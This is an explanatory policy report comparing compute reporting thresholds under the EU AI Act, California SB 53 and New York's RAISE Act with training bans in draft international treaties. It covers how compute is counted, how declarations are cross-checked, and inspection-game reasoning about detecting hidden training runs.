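# Verifying and enforcing AI compute limits: reporting thresholds compared with training bans

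## What separates a reporting threshold from a training ban?

Companies train large AI models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Lawmakers have begun to base rules on the total number of calculations, one of the few facts about a model that can be expressed as a single figure. A reporting threshold requires developers to notify an authority or accept scrutiny if a model exceeds a set total, but still lets them train it. A training ban prohibits anyone from training a model above the set total. The European Union has a reporting threshold in force, while training bans so far exist in proposals for international agreements intended to prevent catastrophes from very advanced AI.

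Reporting thresholds and training bans are both defined by an amount of compute, but they differ greatly in what it takes to verify compliance. A regulator administering a reporting threshold deals mainly with developers who have come forward, while the parties to a ban need grounds for believing that nobody anywhere has secretly exceeded the limit.

### Counting the computing

A model consists largely of parameters, numeric values that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. People easily confuse it with speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute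 Thresholds*, show the difference with an older Nvidia chip, the A100. At 312 trillion FLOP/s, one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some rules also set thresholds in FLOP/s, which apply to possession of a large computer regardless of what its owner does with it.

There are two ways to calculate the total compute used in training. The first starts from the design of the model. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter in use on each token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), an approximation that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses. Meta's largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together, then by six, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reports. The second way uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast.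 The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both. Having two methods helps anyone checking a developer's arithmetic, because a false total would have to match both the data center's records and the model's size.

There is less agreement on which computing to count toward the total. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of data, then post-train it in further runs that teach it to follow instructions or reason better. The EU's law counts both, plus the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning (a common kind of post-training) usually added about 1%, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it every time would be a nuisance.

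Ambiguity about what counts toward a compute limit does little harm under a reporting threshold, since a developer near the line can simply report. Under a training ceiling, it leads to disputes over whether someone has broken a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore specifies how operations at different numerical precisions count and sets a separate, lower ceiling for the post-training of older models.

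### Why regulators settled on compute

Regulators would presumably prefer to measure a model's danger directly, but nobody knows how to do that before the model exists, so they use compute as a substitute. Heim and Koessler justify this with a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data) in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more damage, through misuse or because people rely on them more heavily. None of these correlations is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

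Training compute is a practical measure for setting limits. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, because they plan any run that uses tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer used without looking at the model or the data. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score, which a developer might lower slightly while losing very little, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

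Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Ten thousand AI chips are also much harder to move across a border than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million, based on an hourly price they call optimistic, and that a 10²⁶ run costs ten times as much, so a high threshold would not affect most startups and universities.

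Researchers disagree about whether compute tracks danger closely enough to justify such rules, and Heim and Koessler set out to answer Sara Hooker's 2024 critique.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a crude measure and should trigger only light, provisional duties. They would use it to pick out models for a closer look, then test those models to decide which precautions each needs. A reporting threshold fits this approach, but a training ceiling does not, because it bans training on the basis of compute alone. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities than compute, but they hold that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and that discovering them only afterwards is dangerous. They therefore respond to much the same uncertainty by setting a low ceiling on compute.

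### The two rules side by side

| | Reporting trigger | Training ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The developer, by informing an authority | Every developer, by stopping short of the line; under a treaty, each state must also stop everyone on its territory |
| When | By a deadline, which may fall before, during or after training | Before the run's total reaches the line |
| What counts as a breach | Training above the line without a truthful report | Training above the line |
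| What a missed breach costs | The authority loses time in which to examine the model | A forbidden model exists, and its holders can copy and use it |

A reporting threshold allows a company to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP as long as it reports the training honestly. A company that doesn't report will often be exposed when it sells the model, because a powerful product invites questions about how much compute was used to train it. Companies train most models of this size to sell them, though a developer that keeps its model for internal use is harder to detect. Under a training ban, a developer that exceeds the limit has a strong reason to hide the model and may profit from it in secret.

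The consequences of missing a breach differ even more. A regulator who learns late of an unreported model can still demand tests and tighter security, but cannot undo any harm already done. Training a model in breach of a ceiling is much harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues argue that if such a model is dangerous to run, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which takes more invasive measures. They also think that a single successful breach by anyone, anywhere, could lead to human extinction. A government that does not share this fear will consider a missed breach less serious and will tolerate less intrusion to prevent one.

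Even on their view, not every breach would be a disaster. They set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a buffer, and dozens of existing models were trained with more compute than that. A run slightly over the ceiling would probably produce nothing new, at least until better training methods eliminate the buffer.

A single regime can include both a reporting threshold and a ban. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves runs under 10²² FLOP free of oversight, requires advance reports for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans anything larger. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate three proposals with two thresholds, and in all three the upper threshold is a hundred times the lower. In the middle band, Scher and colleagues also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before a run begins, and the other two proposals require a licence. Once an authority can refuse, an unapproved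 run in the middle band is as illegal as a run above the upper threshold, and verifiers have to look for hidden runs from the lower threshold upwards, a duty that a reporting requirement alone does not create.

Reporting thresholds and training bans both apply to training. Running a finished model, known as inference, uses the same chips, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes an obligation on inference.

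### From FLOP to chips and days

Inspectors cannot see FLOP. They can see chips, buildings and power lines, so anyone who wants to check a compute limit has to translate.

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI computing, describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA lists its speed for 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 binary digits, as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. The dense speed, without the shortcut, is half as high, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic utilization, and 40% is a reasonable working figure. The conversion then goes as follows:

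- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip
- 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day
- 10²⁵ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. A developer can use 290,000 chip-days by running 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for 290 days.

| Training compute | Chip-days | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
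| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Meta's run is consistent with the 40% figure. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), which models the performance of such systems, Meta reached 38 to 43% utilization on 16,384 H100s. At those rates, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 63 to 71 days of unbroken computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a safety experiment on filtering training data, achieved 56% on 128 H100s, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300. Across that range, the 29 days on 10,000 H100s could be as few as 21 or as many as 55. The B300 still does more useful work at 21% than an H100 does at 40%, because its peak is higher, at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

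The *Deep Ignorance* run took about five days and, by the same arithmetic, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Even a modest research project like this would fall within the range where Scher and colleagues want inspectors to approve training runs.

Numerical precision matters as well, because an H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization. The same run would take about two and a half times as long in 16-bit at 40%. Estimates of how quickly somebody could break a ceiling often differ only because of these assumptions.

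Since data centers contain many kinds of chip, analysts measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Scher and colleagues define the unit by speed on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips equal to about 2.3 H100s. The choice seldom changes the ratio between two chips by much, because most chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

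A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid a training run that 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete in about a month. Those chips are less than a thousandth of the world's stock, which exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the ceiling.

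### Checking, stopping, and what nobody has declared

Verification means checking whether a party keeps a rule, and enforcement means what others do to prevent, stop or punish a breach. Solving one problem does not solve the other, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, leaving the response open. Under a domestic law, one body can handle both, as the European Commission does for large AI models. Rival states have no such body, and detecting a breach helps only if other governments can act before the training run finishes. In the example of 10,000 chips and a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, they would have 29 days at most.

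Verifiers also have to distinguish declared compute, the chips and workloads that a party has disclosed to them, from undeclared compute, which is everything else. They check whether declared chips did what their owner claims, but must first discover that undeclared chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known chips and tracking of newly made ones to remain fairly effective as the compute limit drops, and expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first.

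A reporting threshold can work tolerably well on declared compute alone if the developers it covers want to sell openly and fear the penalties for lying. Declared compute is not enough to enforce a training ban, because a government could account for every chip-hour in every declared data center and still not know whether someone had carried out a forbidden run elsewhere.

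## How do today's reporting rules check what developers declare?

The European Union, California and New York each use a compute threshold to decide which AI developers must give the authorities information. In all three places, the developer calculates its own compute use. Officials can punish violations, and in Europe they can demand to see a great deal, but none of them independently measures a training run.

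### Notifying Brussels

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from the day the model meets the threshold or, if earlier, the day the provider knows that it will.

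The notification period should usually start before training does, because the European Commission's guidelines say it expects companies to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep tracking its compute, because any later training it does on the model adds to the same total. The notification can be short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it.

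A provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. It has to make the case itself, and it must meet all the duties while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on safeguards to make the case, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

Even without a notification, the Commission can designate a model that the provider failed to report, or one trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

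### What goes into the number

Providers may calculate compute from hardware (the chips and their running time) or from architecture (the model's parameters and tokens). Operations at every numerical precision count equally. One model in the guidelines used 370,000 H100 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

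The provider must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the provider generates 100 artificial training examples for its private use and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and artificial data that anyone can download.

It can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. A company could therefore train a very large parent, distil it into a smaller model that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, and sell only the smaller model. The parent may also escape notification if it never reaches the EU market.

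The guidelines allow an error margin of 30%. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission can tolerate this error because it can ask a borderline provider for more information.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate the model directly.

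The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the source code, the weights (the model's learned parameters) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they tested.

These powers are more useful for examining what a model can do than for establishing how much compute was used to train it. The weights reveal the number of parameters, but officials would still need the provider's records to learn how many tokens the model was trained on. The regulation lets officials request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but does not mention the cluster that trained it.

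*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Providers risk this fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for breaking the underlying rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Even before formal proceedings begin, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage.

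The Commission has held these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and describes technical dialogue with providers as its preferred first step.

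Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel therefore does not directly cover a missing notification under Article 52.

### Cross-checking a declared total

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined how a regulator could tell whether the number in a notification is true. They did this for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The easiest check they found is to require both the hardware count and the architecture count and compare them.

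An honest provider's two figures should be fairly close. Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. A third estimate can be made from energy use, which the Act already requires providers to document.

Suppose a provider trained a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reported a hardware-based estimate of only 9 × 10²⁴. That would be half the estimate based on training tokens, but honest estimates sometimes differ by as much. A provider cheating more carefully would understate chip-hours and training tokens in the same proportion, so that the two estimates matched.

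Erben and colleagues concede that comparing documents cannot detect fraud, and that direct confirmation would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware. The Commission's guidelines do not make even this comparison routine, since providers may choose one method. Officials could, however, use Article 91 to request the inputs to the other.

Cloud companies hold better evidence because their billing and maintenance require them to know how many chips a customer rented, how long they rented them and how the chips were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the run's size.

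The evidence has gaps, though. A customer could split the work among several cloud companies, and some developers are so close to their cloud company that its records are hardly independent. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe and that the Commission's legal authority to demand such data is unclear. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof.

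### Runs that nobody declares

The checks described so far work only when a provider has notified officials of a training run. To find an unreported run, officials need some other reason to look at the company.

Erben and colleagues describe several possible sources of information for checking developers' declarations. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. Regulators could keep a register of large clusters and their owners, drawing on company announcements and chip vendors' sales reports. If a training run went unreported, the owners of the largest clusters would be the obvious suspects.

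A regulator could also check a developer's declared compute against the model's performance. More compute generally brings better results, so a model that performs unusually well for its declared total warrants questions. But a developer with better methods would get the same result. Distillation would also produce a model that outperforms its declared total, without breaking the counting rules.

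Employees could know facts that the documents leave out. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of its rules, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at developers and cloud companies. This seems one of the more promising measures, since it costs little and could expose false figures even when the developer's and the cloud company's match. It depends on an employee who knows the true total and is willing to come forward.

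Erben and colleagues themselves expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new laws or international agreements.

### California and New York

The two American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. One of them, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the act's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

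New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the act's duties, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
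| Duties of all covered developers | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents |
| Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Register with the state; publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
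| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Registration open; in force from 1 January 2027 |

California uses training compute to decide which developers must report, but its law does not require them to report the compute itself. Their transparency reports must include details such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. State officials therefore receive no compute figure to cross-check, and a developer that wrongly places itself below 10²⁶ operations files nothing.

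SB 53 can apply to models that a developer has never put on sale, which the European rules may miss. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

The Californian law also protects whistleblowers who alert regulators or their employer to violations of the law, or to dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). This would presumably protect an engineer who reported that a company had miscounted its compute to avoid its duties. Employees in New York can rely on the state's general law against retaliation, section 740 of the Labor Law.

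New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not name the companies it covers, but Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among those that must register. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

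Congress could still override the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. President Trump had warned states against regulating AI six months earlier, but Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so. New York's preparations in November suggest that its officials expected to enforce their law on schedule.

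### Washington's compute trigger and its successor

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold was high for its time, and Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the EU's lower threshold was immediately relevant, while the American one was not.

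The order included two of the measures that Erben and colleagues later discussed for Europe. It required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who used their hardware to train highly capable models. Officials can compare a developer's own declaration with reports of this kind, which the three laws described above do not require.

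In June 2026 a new executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The process would start with a planned release rather than a training compute total, which a developer can foresee before the run begins. Officials could test the finished model and learn far more about its capabilities than they would from a FLOP figure. But they would get access only after training, and a company that keeps a model for its own use has no release date to start the process.

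### Would anyone notice a missing report?

Few enough models exceed the European threshold that outsiders can keep track of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number at around 20 in early 2025. It has probably risen a lot since then, because the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

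Counts of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are less certain, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders largely have to infer it from chip numbers, training time and model size. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times that threshold.

An outside estimate can show that a model exceeded 10²⁶ if the estimate is far enough above that figure. If the estimate for Grok 4 were too high by a factor of two, the model would still be well over 10²⁶. An estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁶ with the same uncertainty would not show whether a model exceeded 10²⁶, because the true figure could be 6.5 × 10²⁵.

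Even a factor of two depends on the developer having disclosed something useful. Of the companies whose reasoning models Erben and colleagues mention, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Researchers can compare such a list with their own estimates. They would notice if a famous model were missing, but would be much less likely to notice the omission of a little-known model slightly above the threshold.

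In its account of the year before August 2026, the Commission describes receiving information from providers and holding dialogues with them. It identifies no late, missing or disputed notifications. This is weak evidence of good compliance, because the Commission has to protect confidential information, could not fine anyone during that year, and cannot list omissions it has not discovered.

### Is self-reporting adequate?

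*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing reporting regimes rely on developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them. Authorities also have no technical means of establishing that a developer has disclosed every relevant run, or that it has not avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across reporting boundaries. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that a fixed threshold rewards developers for using techniques that improve a model while saving training compute, even if the model is no less dangerous.

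The European system addresses the problem of incentives reasonably well, because a provider that engineers a powerful model to finish at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP gains little if the Commission designates the model anyway. Erben and colleagues give much the same answer to Sara Hooker's objection that small models increasingly outperform large ones. This approach requires an AI Office with enough staff to notice such models. The text of SB 53 gives California no such power, and a model below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under that law, however capable it is.

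The criticism that the figures are unverified is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on what a regulator uses them for. The Commission uses them to decide which models deserve attention. Most of the relevant providers have already signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks, so reporting a false figure would save them little work and expose them to a heavy fine. Their incentives would be completely different under a rule that forbids training.

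Self-reporting is probably adequate for identifying which models officials should examine from large companies that sell openly in Europe. It is a poor way to determine whether a model's training compute is slightly above or below a threshold, and it offers little protection against a developer that does not sell or share its model.

California's legislators seem to have recognized part of the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a given model.

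## Why does a ban need more than self-reporting?

A company that misreports its compute in Europe gains little and risks a heavy fine. Under a training ban, by contrast, a violator could gain a very valuable model by training it in secret, and if the violator is a state, no regulator can fine it.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose that a party gains B from a breach nobody detects and loses S from a breach somebody does detect, both compared with keeping the rule. If the chance of detection is p, the breach is worth (1 − p)B − pS on average. That is a losing bet when:

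p > B / (B + S)

A firm that dodges a report might gain B = 1 by avoiding the extra work, and lose S = 10 through the fine and embarrassment if caught. Any chance of detection above 1/11, about 9%, should deter it. A state that hopes a forbidden training run will give it a strategic lead might gain B = 10 from that lead, and lose S = 5 through sanctions if caught. Deterring that state takes a chance of detection above 10/15, about 67%.

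The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the required checking depends on the temptation. Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for detection here, because other countries would have to raise S from 5 to 100 to bring the state's figure down to 9% by punishment alone.

A regulator could plausibly reach 9% without an extensive verification system, since an employee might talk or a cloud company's records might not match the declaration. Reaching 67% against a state is harder, because most of the checks that work on companies depend on the government's cooperation. A government running a secret project can tell its cloud companies to keep quiet, and no foreign official can compel it to hand over the companies' records.

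*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the standard game-theory version of this bet. An inspector decides whether to look, and may look but still miss the culprit. The chance of detection, p, is therefore the probability that the inspector looks multiplied by the probability that looking catches the culprit. If inspectors recognize a forbidden run only half the time, even constant inspection gives p = 50%, and the state in the example goes ahead with the run.

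Inspection costs money, so an inspector who expects everyone to comply has no reason to visit, and a party that expects no visit has no reason to comply. In the game's only stable outcome, inspection and violation each happen some of the time. A city can tolerate that for parking offences, but to avoid it, a treaty would have to commit its inspectors to visiting whether or not they suspected a violation.

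### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality describes a single bet, but real parties deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that lies to the European Commission will need the Commission's goodwill for its next model. A state that other countries catch cheating may lose their trust in unrelated negotiations. It may also lose the ban itself, which it presumably signed to restrain its rivals. Reputation and repeated dealings both raise S, so deterrence requires a lower chance of detection.

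False alarms, by contrast, raise both figures because they make compliance less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse and fully punish 10% of honest parties, the firm's figure doubles from 9% to 18%, and the state's rises from 67% to 70%.

Repeated inspections also let a violator learn when another is unlikely. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic model in which an inspector has too few inspections to cover every period, and the other side can count them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year of suspected sites on any one party's territory. A government that had received its twentieth in September could expect no more that year unless the United States and China agreed to raise the limit.

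The inequality's most serious omission is time. It assumes that every detected breach is punished, but detection does little good if the violator already has the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a deadline for detection in a game between two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI, one of which is six months behind the other. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and resumes development too.

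In those terms, B is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and S is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so deterrence requires a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or 32%. The payoffs are illustrative, as Gan stresses, and the chance counts only discoveries made within a response window. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so the leader has that long to discover the breach and respond. A 32% chance over 12 months is a low bar, which monitoring would meet even if it took 31 months on average to uncover a breach.

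The window shrinks, however, because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. After two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. The same monitoring would then have only a 17% chance of finding the breach in time.

The window could be much shorter still if a breach succeeds as soon as the training run ends. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes about 29 days, and monitoring that was adequate for Gan's 12-month window would have about a 3% chance of detecting it in that time. To reach the 67% chance of detection in the earlier example, verifiers would need to detect an ongoing breach in about 26 days on average.

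### A missed report and a missed run

Deterring a breach is also weaker than preventing it. At the 32% threshold, a country in Gan's game has no reason to cheat. But its leader might miscalculate, or value a strategic lead more than Gan assumes, and an attempt would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence, and over four times as much as either country in the example would pay for.

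How much an unreported training run matters depends on what the threshold is for. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter to trigger further scrutiny. Such a filter can miss some runs and still be useful, because the scrutiny can still come later.

A ban has no later stage at which to catch violations that were missed. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. A nuclear treaty can be fairly successful despite four failures in more than half a century, but a single failure would breach the standard that Scher and colleagues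 set.

If a ban must stop every forbidden run, even a high detection rate falls short once there are many attempts. Suppose verifiers stop 90% of forbidden runs in time. If ten parties try independently, the chance that verifiers stop all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Treaty members would hope to deter most of those attempts, but they cannot count on deterring every government and company able to assemble the chips.

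The verifier of a ban has to establish that no forbidden run is happening anywhere. Reporting laws leave open whether anyone is hiding a run, but the answer matters much less.

### What a verifier has to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. They began with a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. Their version covers rules on AI models, data and code, and it requires a verifier to confirm four claims:

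- **Declared uses are described accurately.** If the owner of a data center says that its chips spent March serving customers, they did.
- **Declared uses comply with the rules.** An owner might describe a run honestly and hope that nobody notices it lacked an approval.
- **Known data centers have no unexplained compute.** The declared uses must account for all the chip-hours that the site could have supplied, apart from amounts too small to matter.
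- **No large hidden compute exists.** This covers secret data centers as well as big collections of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have occurred, but a violator needs to falsify only one of them and will presumably choose the easiest. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system's chance of detecting a breach is roughly the chance at its weakest point. If verifiers would catch 95% of false descriptions, 95% of rule violations and 90% of unexplained compute, but only 20% of hidden data centers, the state in the earlier example faces a 20% risk of being caught. Deterring it takes a 67% risk, so more cameras in known data centers would not change its decision.

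A state could get around the weakest-point rule by splitting a violation into parts small enough to escape notice. For example, it could do part of a run on unexplained chip-hours in known data centers and the rest at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

A compute ceiling makes one of the four checks easy. Once a verifier trusts the description of a run, it only has to compare the run's total compute with the ceiling to decide whether the run complies. A rule about dangerous capabilities would instead require difficult and disputed tests. But a ceiling makes the check for unexplained compute demanding, because even a small share of a data center's chips can do a large run. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 290 days.

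Narrower rules need fewer checks. Baker and colleagues point out that accurate declarations are enough for a rule that only requires a company to carry out a particular workload. A rule that limits how much hardware a party may own only requires a search for hidden compute, because the chips' use doesn't matter. A ban on training alone falls in between, because the verifier has to know which chips could be training but doesn't have to confirm exactly what the others did for their users.

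Koopmanschap and Barten cut the same problem differently. They start from the facilities that verifiers monitor, which they call the control regime, and ask how a violation could still happen. A monitored facility could break the rules, which they call escape from the control regime. Newly made chips could go somewhere unmonitored, which is uncontrolled resource acquisition. Or existing chips could already be somewhere unmonitored, which is hidden capacity. Although they do not line these up with the four claims, the correspondence is fairly direct:

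| Claim to verify (Baker and colleagues) | How a violator could falsify it | Sub-problem (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are described accurately | Record a training run as customer service | Preventing escape from the control regime |
| Declared uses comply with the rules | Declare a run that lacks approval | Preventing escape from the control regime |
| Known data centers have no unexplained compute | Leave some chip-hours out of the records | Preventing escape from the control regime |
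| No large hidden compute exists | Divert new chips on their way from the factory | Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition |
| No large hidden compute exists | Keep existing chips off the declaration | Detecting hidden capacity |

Hidden compute can come from new or existing chips, and verifiers need different methods for each. A few factories make the new chips, so verifiers can track those from the start, but existing chips could be anywhere. If verifiers control all new production, they need to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, new chips could keep adding to that stock, and verifiers would have to keep searching.

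Baker and colleagues deal almost entirely with detecting violations, while Koopmanschap and Barten want to make violations impossible at monitored facilities and would cut the power to those facilities as a last resort.

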